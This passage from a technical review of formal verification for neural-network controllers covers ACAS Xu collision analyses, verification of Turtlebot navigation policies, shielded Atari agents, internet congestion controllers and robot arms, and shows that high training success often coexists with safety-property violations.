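The competition uses 186 pairs instead of 171 because it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks. If the 2017 verdicts stand, 9 of the 20 pairs that Reluplex left undecided or didn't test hold, and 11 are violated. Some of the added pairs are questionable safety requirements. For example, the competition applies property 3 to networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation. "Clear of conflict" can be reasonable advice in that situation, even if the intruder is straight ahead.

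Some networks are now known to violate some of the ten properties, so the 
partial results no longer reflect the limits of the verifiers. About a quarter of the network-property pairs have a counterexample, and more computing time won't change that.

### Compression errors and table errors

The counterexample to property 8 comes from compressing the table into networks, because the table gives different advice for the same input. The cause of the property 2 violations is less clear. In the related system that Sydney Katz and colleagues studied, the designers included the previous advisory in the state so they could penalise reversing or strengthening it. If the ACAS Xu table has similar penalties, the networks may have copied their bias from the table.

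Networks that agree with the table could still be unsafe, because the table itself could lead to collisions. Jeannin and colleagues used formal models of aircraft motion to look for regions in which an ACAS X table cannot lead to a collision. Guy Katz and colleagues suggest combining that approach with Reluplex to check whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

Sydney Katz and colleagues compared a table with its networks in VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on the version of ACAS X that advises aircraft to climb or descend. Its networks have four inputs and nine possible advisories, so the results don't carry over directly to the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

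Their method divides the input domain into cells and uses a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give in each cell. It then works backwards from near mid-air collisions, which have probability 1. For any other cell k,

P(k) = max over a of Σ pᵢ · max over k′ of P(k′)

The first maximum is over the advisories possible in the cell. Each advisory has several random outcomes i with probabilities pᵢ, and the second maximum is over the cells k′ that the aircraft could enter under that outcome. Because both maxima take the worst case, P(k) is an upper bound on the true probability.

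The result guarantees that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. This is not a risk per flight, because in the model the aircraft always end up within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and only a difference in altitude can prevent a collision. The ownship also responds a second late and accelerates in the opposite direction to its advisory 20% of the time.

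The bound depends on the size of the cells as well as on the networks. In a simplified version with the intruder's vertical speed fixed, 340,000 cells gave a bound of 1, which is no guarantee. With 12 million cells, the bound for the same networks fell to 0.0268. The full analysis took about ten days, and a longer one would probably give a lower bound.

For the table, the same model gave collision probabilities slightly lower than the bounds for the networks. Part of this difference comes from the worst-case assumptions, because the bounds were also higher than the collision rates in simulations of the networks. Compression therefore seems to add little risk in this system. Some of the table's own risk is unavoidable for any controller, since pilots sometimes do the opposite of what the system advises.

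### Collisions under ideal conditions

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the original 45 networks without any such randomness. In their model, the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They define a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

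Like Sydney Katz and colleagues, they worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.3 million groups and calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks to check whether the output would have been the advisory that leads to the collision. If the networks gave that advisory, they went back another second. The search ends when no earlier state is left or when it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

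To make the number of states finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. When they found a collision, they replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding. Finding an encounter that still ended in a collision usually took less than a minute.

In one of these encounters, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft still pass within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that the turn can start earlier. The choice of a weak turn also contributed to the near miss. In their model, the ownship starts about 6,500 feet to one side of the intruder's path, and an immediate strong right turn would have brought it only about 3,900 feet closer, leaving it more than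 2,500 feet from the path.

A second encounter is more worrying. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and is already moving away from the intruder's path. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if the ownship flew straight. Instead, the networks advise a series of right turns that take the ownship back across the intruder's path, and the aircraft come within 254 feet of each other.

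Bak and Tran point out that a common measure of such systems can hide this kind of failure. The measure compares the number of near mid-air collisions in simulations with and without the system. A system that prevents many collisions scores well even if it causes a few.

In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment θ jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran consider the likely cause.

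The networks could satisfy all ten properties everywhere and still produce the first two collisions, because neither encounter passes through any property's input set. The ownship is too slow for the first four properties, and the other six cover different headings or values of τ.

Networks can also violate a property without causing collisions. In many of the unsafe encounters the ownship was slow and the intruder fast, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. After checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes, they proved that the system with rounded inputs has no collisions in that range. All violations of Property 2 fall within the same range, because the property applies only to ownship speeds of at least 1,145 feet per second.

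This proof has two gaps. It covers only the networks with rounded inputs, and the original networks could behave differently between grid points. A designer could close the first gap by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, though the advice would be slightly less precise. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can enter and leave the 500-foot zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks.

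Bak and Tran found another collision on the original networks just below the safe range, with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second. It barely counts as a collision, since the aircraft came within 498.5 feet of each other and the limit was 500, but it leaves little room to relax the speed restriction.

Random testing would probably have missed the 964 feet per second case. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters, with starting conditions spread evenly over the operating range. Batches averaged about 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude. When one was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, as in the 964 case, they averaged 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulations, the fastest ownship in a collision of this second kind flew at 343 feet per second.

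These rates don't measure the risk in real traffic, where some combinations of speed and heading are more likely than others. An earlier evaluation of the compressed system drew encounters from a model of actual aircraft manoeuvres and included sensor noise. It estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000, but couldn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the networks.

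## 780 robot navigation policies

Amir and colleagues verified 780 controllers, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training. Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, these controllers learned from a reward that penalized collisions. Even so, 752 violated at least one of three collision properties, and only 2 satisfied all six properties in the study.

### The robot and its reward

The wheeled robot from the first section is a Turtlebot 3, a research platform about 14 centimetres wide and 18 long. It has to reach its target without a map. Its seven laser beams are 30 degrees apart and reach up to a metre. The seven readings and the target's direction and distance feed two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each. "Forward" moves the robot 5 centimetres, while "left" and "right" turn it 30 degrees on the spot. The network has 483 weights and biases, compared with 13,305 in a single ACAS Xu network.

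The reward at each step is

r = 3·(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.001

where dₜ is the distance to the target after step t. The robot also receives 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision.

Amir and colleagues used three training algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Reinforce adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, making actions followed by high rewards more likely. PPO also adjusts probabilities, but it uses a second network to estimate future rewards and limits how much one update can change the controller.

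Amir and colleagues ran each algorithm with 52 random seeds, which fix the initial weights and the random choices made during training. They saved five versions per seed at different stages of training, giving 260 models per algorithm. Reinforce and PPO controllers choose actions at random according to learned probabilities, but for verification the researchers always took the most likely action.

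### Three collision properties and three loops

The inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a laser reading of 0.2 means 0.2 metres. The laser sits in the middle of the robot, whose body takes up the first 0.135 metres. A forward step covers another 0.05 metres, so moving forward is unsafe when an obstacle is closer than 0.185 metres.

| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | Centre reading between 0.135 and 0.185, the other six at least 0.2 | Don't move forward |
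| Left collision | Same, but the short reading is 30 degrees left of centre | Don't move forward |
| Right collision | Same, but the short reading is 30 degrees right of centre | Don't move forward |
| Alternating loop | All readings at least 0.2 | Don't turn right and then immediately left |
| Left cycle | All readings at least 0.2 during a full rotation | Don't turn left 12 times in a row |
| Right cycle | Same | Don't turn right 12 times in a row |

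In all six, the target can be in any direction, at a scaled distance of at least 0.2.

The collision properties are single-step and have large input sets. If every laser reading can range from 0.135 to 1, each set fills about 3% of the input domain, whereas ACAS Xu property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of its own. The sets include readings from ordinary scenes, such as a flat wall 0.18 metres ahead, which gives 0.18 at the centre, then 0.21 and 0.36 on either side, and 1 at the edges. They also include combinations of readings that only an odd arrangement of posts would produce.

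The loop properties concern several decisions in a row. If the robot turns right and then left, it faces the same way as before and receives the same inputs, so a deterministic controller repeats the two turns forever. Twelve 30-degree turns in one direction also return the robot to its original heading. A controller that picks its actions at random would eventually leave the loop, so for Reinforce and PPO the loop results apply only to the deterministic versions.

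Amir and colleagues checked these properties without a model of the environment by making the angle between the beams equal to the turning angle. After a right turn, six of the seven readings are the old ones shifted by one place, and only one is new. The robot stays in the same spot, so the shift gives the next observation exactly. The query for a full cycle contains 12 copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total.

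A violation counted only if the forbidden action had the highest output by a clear margin. For the collision properties, this margin was the 75th percentile of the gap between the two highest outputs in about 4,000 ordinary decisions. So when the verifier reported a collision, the output for "forward" led the others by more than the top output does in three quarters of ordinary decisions. A model that passed may still break the property by less than the margin, so 752 is a lower limit, and even the two models that passed all six properties passed only a weakened version of them.

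### What the verifier found

The table gives the number of models that passed, violated the property or remained undecided, out of 260 per algorithm.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 12 / 248 / 0 | 6 / 254 / 0 | 63 / 197 / 0 |
| Left collision | 1 / 259 / 0 | 5 / 255 / 0 | 64 / 196 / 0 |
| Right collision | 2 / 258 / 0 | 8 / 252 / 0 | 53 / 207 / 0 |
| Alternating loop | 0 / 260 / 0 | 115 / 145 / 0 | 45 / 214 / 1 |
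| Left cycle | 77 / 56 / 127 | 185 / 5 / 70 | 198 / 26 / 36 |
| Right cycle | 61 / 56 / 143 | 97 / 120 / 43 | 198 / 30 / 32 |

The 752 models with a collision violation include all 260 DDQN models, 256 Reinforce models and 236 PPO models. PPO models had the fewest collision violations but were more prone to alternating loops than Reinforce models. The only two models that passed all six checks were PPO models. One moves forward when an obstacle is slightly more than 0.42 metres ahead, while the other never moves forward when an obstacle is within 0.88 metres.

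The verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, had up to 12 hours for each of the 4,680 queries. It usually settled collision queries within seconds and alternating-loop queries within minutes. About 9.6% of all queries timed out. All of the timeouts were on queries about 12-step cycles, 29% of which timed out. The timeouts don't affect the count of 778 failing models, because Marabou found a counterexample to at least one property for each of them.

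Amir and colleagues then ran flawed policies on a physical Turtlebot, which showed the unwanted behaviour the verifier had predicted. The failures can therefore occur outside the simulator, but these trials don't measure how often a robot in use would fail in these ways.

They also tested a gradient-based search, which takes less computation than verification. It starts at the centre of the input set and repeatedly changes the inputs in the direction that most favours the forbidden action. The verifier found violations in 2,126 of the 2,340 pairs of a model and a collision property, and the search found 1,421 of them. The search found no violations in the other 919 pairs, although 705 of these (77%) had one.

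The missed violations also distort the comparison between algorithms. The verifier found almost the same number of violations for DDQN and Reinforce, 765 and 761, but the search found 405 and 671, which makes DDQN look much safer. The search made only 40 steps of 0.01 from a single starting point, so it couldn't reach the most extreme target angles. More starting points and longer runs would probably have found more violations.

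### The chance of passing several properties

The PPO models passed the left, forward and right collision properties 64, 63 and 53 times. If passing one property had no bearing on passing another, the expected number of models that pass all three would be

260 × (64/260) × (63/260) × (53/260) ≈ 3.2

In fact, 24 models passed all three. For Reinforce, the same calculation predicts 0.004 models, and 4 passed.

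Versions from the same seed resemble each other, so 260 models provide less evidence than 260 separate training runs. In the extreme case, all five versions of a seed would always pass or fail together, and the 24 models would amount to about 5 seeds, compared with the 0.6 expected under independence. Five or more would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 times, so the correlation is probably real.

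Shared counterexamples cannot explain it, because no single input can violate two of the collision properties. Each property requires its short reading to be at most 0.185, and the other two require that same reading to be at least 0.2. A more likely cause is a general tendency of the network. A network that turns away whenever any reading ahead is small will satisfy all three properties.

Because of this correlation, a longer list of similar properties is less demanding than it looks. An average of 60 PPO models passed each collision property, and 24 passed all three. Each additional property therefore kept, on average, about 63% of the remaining models, compared with 23% if passing one property were independent of passing another.

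PPO models that passed the collision checks did not appear more likely to pass the loop checks. Of the 24 that passed the collision checks, 2 also passed the three loop checks, while the overall PPO pass rates would predict 2.4 if the two results were independent. This fits the explanation, because a network that avoids collisions by turning readily would not necessarily avoid turning forever. The left-turning robot from the first section is an extreme example, since it satisfies every collision property but violates the left cycle.

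Adding properties to the list can never increase the number of models that pass all of them, and that number can't exceed the number that pass the hardest property. When the properties are unrelated, the number falls quickly even if each property is easy to pass. With 20 independent properties that 90% of models each pass, only about 12% of models pass all 20.

### Seeds and stopping times

The collision penalty does little to discourage rare collisions, because the score is an average over runs. A collision lowers a run's return by at most about 5 points: the penalty of 1, the lost bonus of 1, and up to 3 in lost progress if distances are scaled to at most 1. One collision in 10,000 runs therefore lowers the average return by at most 0.0005, while shortening every run by one step raises it by 0.001. A controller that takes slightly shorter routes and occasionally crashes can score higher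 than one that never crashes.

Failures can be much rarer than that. One of the CartPole decision trees that König and colleagues verified breaks its safety constraint from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including an episode that starts from such a state.

When two policies score the same, factors other than the score determine which one training produces. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ in internal structure. No reward based on those states and actions can favour one of these policies over another, but they may act differently in states that none of them visits.

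Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, located the inputs on which individual networks fail. They first trained five networks from different random seeds on a simple grid task and tested each for about 120,000 steps without a collision. The verifier still found violations in every network. The unsafe inputs lay in different parts of the grid for each network, although the task treats all cells alike.

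The same comparison was repeated with a navigating robot that has 15 laser beams and continuous speeds. Five PPO networks collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary test runs. When runs started near a network's own counterexamples, the rate rose to between 17% and 23%. But when the other four networks started near the first network's counterexamples, they collided in only 1% to 3% of runs. Situations that were dangerous for one network were ordinary for the others, even though all five had the same task, algorithm and settings, so a verification result for one seed doesn't carry over to another.

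The point where training stops also matters. In the grid task, Corsi, Amir and colleagues compared versions of one model that were 20 updates apart. In one corner, the share of unsafe inputs fell to zero and then rose again, while unsafe inputs appeared elsewhere.

Amir and colleagues looked for the same instability in their 12-step cycles by counting cases in which a property held at one stage of training and failed at a later one. They found 21 cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO. Longer training can thus undo a property while the success rate stays high. PPO's count is plausibly low because PPO limits the size of each update.

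Amir and colleagues propose using verification to select the best model from a pool of candidates that seem equal by score. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023) takes a similar approach in a simulated colon, selecting only policies that satisfy all safety constraints. Selection requires at least one good candidate, however, and none of the 260 DDQN models in the Turtlebot study qualified.

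### Larger networks and newer algorithms

These networks are tiny by current standards. To speed up verification, Amir and colleagues used the smallest layers that kept the success rate high, with 16 units instead of the 64 in earlier work. Larger networks with better sensors might satisfy the properties.

Neither missing information nor too small a network explains the collision violations. The properties apply only where the readings show an obstacle ahead and free space to turn, and 28 models of the same size passed all three collision checks.

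Corsi, Amir and colleagues tested the effect of network size. In the navigation task, networks with two layers of 32 units violated the properties on an average of 1.69% of the input domain. The average was 2.14% for four layers of 128 units, 2.52% for four layers of 256 and 4.59% for six layers of 256. Each average covers only four models and the first three ranges overlap widely, so the trend is uncertain, but these results give no evidence that larger networks remove the violations. The rates also help in interpreting the count of 752, since a network can violate a property and still behave correctly on 98% of the inputs.

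Newer algorithms don't fully satisfy their safety properties either. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods, five of which keep a penalty for coming too close to obstacles below a limit, on a Turtlebot with 20 laser readings. They calculated which actions small sensor errors could cause at each state the robot visited, then simulated a sample of those actions. On average, the robot stayed clear of obstacles in 94.1% to 99.1% of states, depending on the method. This test is more lenient than the properties above because it ignores states the robot never visited.

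The method with the lowest average cost, 1.17, was safe in 97.4% of states. The method that He and colleagues propose had a higher cost, 1.52, but was safe in 99.1%. The difference in cost is small compared with the variation between runs. TD3, which was trained without any constraint on cost, was safe in 98.4% of states, more than four of the five constrained methods. This is clearer evidence that constraints on cost don't guarantee safe actions. All the networks had only 26 hidden units per layer, because the verifier couldn't handle large ones.

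Policies with memory show a similar pattern. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average violation rates of about 1% on a 4×4 navigation grid and 13% on an 8×8 grid, despite strong performance in training.

Nobody can yet repeat the Turtlebot study on the largest robot policies. Marzari and colleagues list transformers, the architecture behind most large models, among the open problems of verification. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting the policy in two. A large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives the safety sensor readings and chooses the action. Corsi and colleagues verify only the small network, and the property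 must hold for any numbers the large model sends.

Across four simulated set-ups, the researchers certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the small network's input domain, allowing a small error. The rest includes both violations and undecided inputs. They attribute the difficulty to corner cases and rarely visited regions that provide too little training signal, as in the braking example. They also tested a shield, which replaces unsafe actions and was needed only outside the certified region. In 18 runs on a physical robot, the shield prevented all collisions. Without it, the robot collided in 27.8% of runs. The success rate was 61.1% with or without the shield, so measuring success alone would not have revealed the difference in collisions.

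Evidence about complete large policies comes from test runs instead of proofs. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six published agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of the agents' successful runs included contact with an obstacle. The usual simulator setting lets an agent slide along whatever it hits, so contact does little to hinder it. When the researchers made obstacles block the agents instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

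*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke a safety limit. Some limits are strict, such as moving a nearby object by no more than 5 millimetres, so many of these runs may have been harmless. Still, the most successful policies weren't reliably the safest. GR00T-N1.7 had a success rate 24.8 percentage points higher than the older OpenVLA-7B but completed fewer runs without a violation (72.0% compared with 77.4%).

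## Properties that reward training does secure: Atari agents and network controllers

Some safety properties hold in full even though training doesn't require them. Studies of video-game agents, internet software, a surgical arm and a small boat show which kinds of properties do.

### 43 properties for Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) defines 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari 2600 games, a standard test for reinforcement learning. Some properties, such as never losing a life, apply to many games, while others are specific to one, such as avoiding the cars in Freeway. The researchers call their choice "highly subjective".

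They checked seven pre-trained agents, covering five of the best-known training methods for these games: DQN, A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow. All five methods maximise expected score and include no safety condition.

The check relies on the games being deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agents were deterministic too, so the only variation came from when they took over, which was after one of 30 different waiting times. Each agent therefore had exactly 30 possible runs of a game, and the researchers followed every one to its end, for up to five minutes of play. At each step, a program checked for a violation using the score, the number of lives or the colours of certain pixels.

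This is a closed-loop check in which X contains 30 starting states. It covers those states exhaustively, but it leaves out the other screens an agent could face and the randomness that many Atari tests add during play, such as repeating the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. If we treat the 30 runs as a random sample of a wider set of games, 30 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%, which would produce them about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05).

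In 72 (24%) of the 301 agent-property pairs, the agent fully satisfied the property, meaning that it completed all 30 runs without a violation. No agent fully satisfied 24 of the properties, every agent fully satisfied 4, and only some agents fully satisfied the other 15.

From these numbers, the property seems to matter more than the training method. If each agent-property pair had the same independent 24% chance of success, we would expect about 6 properties that all seven agents fail and almost none that all seven satisfy. Some agents share a training method, but counting only five independent agents raises the expected number of properties that all of them fail to just 11.

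### Shallow and minimal properties

Giacobbe and colleagues expected two groups of properties, shallow and minimal, to be easier. A property is shallow if every violation results from recent actions, meaning the agent could still have avoided it at most 10 frames earlier. A property is minimal if an agent must satisfy it to reach even 10% of a human player's score.

Assault, a shooting game, provides a shallow example. If the player fires too often, the gun overheats and the player loses a life. A bar on the screen shows the temperature, and the player only has to stop firing when the bar is nearly full. Every agent let the gun overheat, probably because the agents' reward is the score and shooting earns points. When an agent loses a life, it misses only the points it might have earned later.

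In Bowling, never missing all the pins is a minimal property but not a shallow one, because the agent makes the bad throw hundreds of frames before the miss. Three of the four properties that every agent satisfied were minimal. Giacobbe and colleagues explain this as a side effect of training for reward, since an agent that violated them would score very little. But "necessary" is a loose term here, because a single bad throw violates the Bowling property without ruining the game.

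Across the study, safety and reward had a correlation of 0.69, so in a linear fit, reward accounts for a little under half of the variation in safety. Part of this link is built in because several properties use the score directly. For example, the program checks that an agent isn't knocked out in Boxing by counting the points lost to the opponent. The correlation therefore doesn't show that agents with higher scores would also satisfy the remaining properties, and the agents with the best scores still let the gun overheat.

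### What "most of the time" can mean

If we count runs, Giacobbe and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time, with relatively rare violations remaining. For most agent-property pairs, either all 30 runs satisfied the property or none did. A DQN agent broke 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and an IQN agent broke 21. No method reached a safety score of 50%.

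A single mistake makes a whole run count as a violation, so an agent can fail every run while playing safely nearly all the time. Suppose an agent makes a mistake every 75 seconds on average, at random times. That is an average of four mistakes in a five-minute game, so it gets through only about 2% of games without one (e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018), and the chance that all 30 of its runs contain a violation is about 57%. When the researchers looked at individual runs, they often found agents that handled dangerous situations correctly but sometimes failed in simple ones.

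So the all-or-nothing distribution doesn't show that agents either have or lack a skill. A moderate rate of mistakes can produce the same pattern.

### A shield that looks five steps ahead

Shallow properties should be easy to enforce from outside the agent, and Giacobbe and colleagues tested this with a shield. Before each action, the shield runs the game forward in the emulator for a fixed number of steps. It blocks any action that cannot lead to a safe path of that length and picks the agent's highest-ranked action from the rest. If no safe path exists, the shield keeps the agent's original choice.

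With 18 possible actions, looking five steps ahead could mean trying 18⁵ paths, or about 1.9 million. The shield usually needs far fewer, because it first tries the path the agent would take and explores others only if that one is unsafe.

With a five-step shield and no retraining, the DQN and IQN agents satisfied all the shallow properties in every run. The shield could not help with Bowling, where the decisive throw comes hundreds of frames before the miss. The DQN agent broke 26 properties in every run without the shield, and it still broke them in every run with it.

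The shielded agents scored only marginally higher on average, so an agent that maximises its score gains almost nothing by removing easy violations. This is some of the study's best evidence for why training leaves them in place.

The Atari shield also has a perfect simulator of its environment, which few real controllers have. Marzari and colleagues note that shields with guarantees have so far worked mainly in small, discrete settings.

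### Newer agents on the same games

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reused the Atari safety labels for five games. Their agents included DreamerV3, a newer agent that learns a model of the game and practises inside it. They trained each agent only once, for 10 million steps, and counted every violation during training, so their totals include early mistakes and don't measure the finished agents.

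The basketball game DoubleDunk gives the clearest comparison. Its safety rules are to stay in bounds and not to shoot before clearing the ball. Four agents reached the same best score of 24:

| Agent | Violations during training |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 with a learned shield | 66,248 |
| IQN | 188,363 |
| DreamerV3 with an adjustable safety penalty | 359,018 |
| DreamerV3 | 877,499 |

The highest count is 13 times the lowest, so you can tell very little from the best score about how often an agent broke the rules. Across all five games, the agent with the fewest violations had 10,936.

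The learned shield needs no emulator. It samples 512 possible futures from DreamerV3's own model and switches to a backup policy if too many look unsafe. It led to fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 in all five games. The adjustable penalty did worse than no penalty in Enduro and KungFuMaster.

Fewer safety violations can also come with either a higher or a lower score in the same game. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield raised DreamerV3's best score from 4,860 to 145,550 while nearly halving the violations. An earlier shield for DreamerV2, in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), cut violations in the same game from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040. Each agent was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

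### Congestion, video and job scheduling

Controllers for computer networks allow stronger checks, because they are small and their inputs have a clear meaning. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, built a tool called whiRL and applied it to three controllers trained by reinforcement learning:

- Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. For each of its last ten decisions, it receives three measurements: whether delays are growing, how long they are compared with the shortest so far, and how many packets it sent for each one that arrived.
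- Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next few seconds of a video.
- DeepRM assigns waiting jobs to the processors and memory of a computing cluster, or waits.

As in the loop checks on the Turtlebot, whiRL links k copies of the network, one for each step of a run, and most inputs carry over from one step to the next. To check that something must eventually happen, whiRL searches for a loop in which it never happens. If the system can't return to an earlier state, whiRL searches for a run of fixed length in which it doesn't happen.

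| Controller | Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions | Eventually change the sending rate | holds for loops of up to 10 steps |
| Aurora | Excellent conditions | Eventually raise the rate | violated |
| Aurora | Heavy packet loss, short delays | Lower the rate at once | violated |
| Aurora | Heavy packet loss, short delays | Eventually lower the rate | holds for loops of up to 8 steps |
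| Pensieve | Fast downloads | Eventually leave the lowest resolution | violated |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads, buffer almost empty | Eventually choose the lowest resolution | holds for up to 8 steps |
| DeepRM | Half the resources free, five small jobs | Schedule a job | holds |
| DeepRM | All resources free, one large job | Schedule it | violated |
| DeepRM | No resources free, five small jobs | Wait | violated |
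| DeepRM | No resources free, five large jobs | Wait | violated |

The table follows Eliyahu and colleagues' definitions, although in one place they describe the proved DeepRM property as the one about a single large job. They also had to retrain Aurora with ReLUs and make the other two controllers deterministic, so the results don't transfer directly to the original systems, some of which have manual rules for overriding the network.

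The two Aurora properties about packet loss cover the same inputs and the same network. Aurora sometimes fails to slow down at once, but whiRL found no loop of up to eight steps in which it never slows down. The property that holds is weaker because it tolerates occasional wrong decisions.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the proofs to runs of any length. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, looks for k bad decisions in a row, starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, no run can go on making bad decisions forever. With k = 5, the tool took about four and a half hours to prove that Aurora always eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss. For Pensieve, k = 1 was enough to prove the property about slow downloads, assuming each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to arrive.

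The two papers report conflicting results on one Aurora property. Eliyahu and colleagues found a two-step loop in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate under excellent conditions. Amir, Schapira and Katz report a proof, with k = 2, that Aurora always eventually raises its rate under those conditions. Their proof rules out two bad decisions in a row, which such a loop would contain. The two results can't both be true of the same network with the same thresholds, so this property isn't a clear success.

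DeepRM, like the robot that only turns left, satisfies a property because its fixed behaviour happens to match it. whiRL 2.0 proved that whenever the queue contains identical jobs, DeepRM ranks scheduling job 2 above waiting, however busy the cluster is. It therefore passes the test in which it should schedule a job, and fails on every input covered by the tests in which it should wait.

Pensieve's reward includes a high penalty for interrupting playback, and Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that this is why it handles slow connections correctly but doesn't always take advantage of fast ones. They also checked Aurora and Pensieve during training. The properties that held at the end already held very early, for Aurora after the first of seven training episodes. Aurora's other properties failed at every stage. If a property fails because the reward leaves it out, more training of the same kind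 may not help.

Orca, a newer controller, has a weakness like the one Eliyahu and colleagues found in Aurora. It adjusts the amount of data a conventional algorithm allows in transit, multiplying it by anything from a quarter to four. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested Orca in *C3*. In one artificial test with short delays, the conventional algorithm proposed more than 100 packets, but Orca repeatedly cut the number to below 50 and left much of the connection unused. Random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay could also make Orca send far too little.

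### A surgical arm and a boat

Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled comparison in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*. In their simulation, a robot arm approaches a kidney tumour and lifts the fat that covers it. They defined 11 properties, each of which forbids the arm from crossing one side of a safe workspace during one of the two phases. They used the PPO algorithm to train policies with and without a penalty for leaving the workspace or touching an organ.

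| Policy | Properties with a violation rate of 0.0% | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4 of 11 | 27.0% |
| Penalty for all limits, halfway through training | 3 of 11 | 39.3% |
| Penalty for all limits, fully trained | 9 of 11 | 3.1% |
| Penalty for the first group of limits only | 8 of 11 | 14.5% |
| Penalty for the second group only | 6 of 11 | 19.7% |
| Penalty for the third group only | 6 of 11 | 15.2% |

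Four properties hold without any penalty, to the precision of the table. Two hold for all six policies, even the half-trained one. The simplest explanation is that the task never requires the arm to move towards those sides of the workspace, so training creates no incentive to cross them.

The full penalty raised the number of properties without violations from four to nine and barely affected the task, with an average tumour visibility of 0.41 compared with 0.42 without the penalty. But the arm still violated the limit on the side of the spine on 24.4% of that property's input set. The policy with a penalty for only the first group never violated that limit, but it violated another on 100% of the inputs. Adding a penalty can therefore secure one property while the policy gets worse on others.

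A penalty doesn't guarantee the property it targets either. Pore and colleagues write that the policies with partial penalties had no violations of their own properties, but their table lists violation rates of 14.3% and 1.6% for two of these policies on limits they trained with.

Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, studied a boat that steers around obstacles on simulated waves. The reward already includes a penalty of 1 for crashing. They compared a value-based method, which estimates how good each of seven steering actions is, with a policy-gradient method that sets the power of the two motors directly. Both reached success rates above 95%. The table gives the average violation rate of the best models from each of three random seeds:

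| Situation and requirement | Value-based, seeds 1 / 2 / 3 | Policy-gradient, seeds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the left: don't turn left | 9.3% / 5.3% / 0.0% | 1.3% / 1.3% / 1.3% |
| Obstacle on the right: don't turn right | 3.0% / 4.1% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.0% / 0.7% |
| Obstacles on both sides: go roughly straight | 7.1% / 6.9% / 3.4% | 3.6% / 6.3% / 3.1% |

With the value-based method, the violation rate for the first property ranges from zero to 9.3% depending on the seed. Results on the Turtlebot varied between seeds in a similar way. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that success and violations are "not necessarily related".

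No seed secured the third property. Each of the first two properties rules out turning one way, so a controller can satisfy it by steering well to the other side. The third involves obstacles on both sides, so steering too far in either direction violates it, which leaves less room for error.

### Conditions that favour full satisfaction

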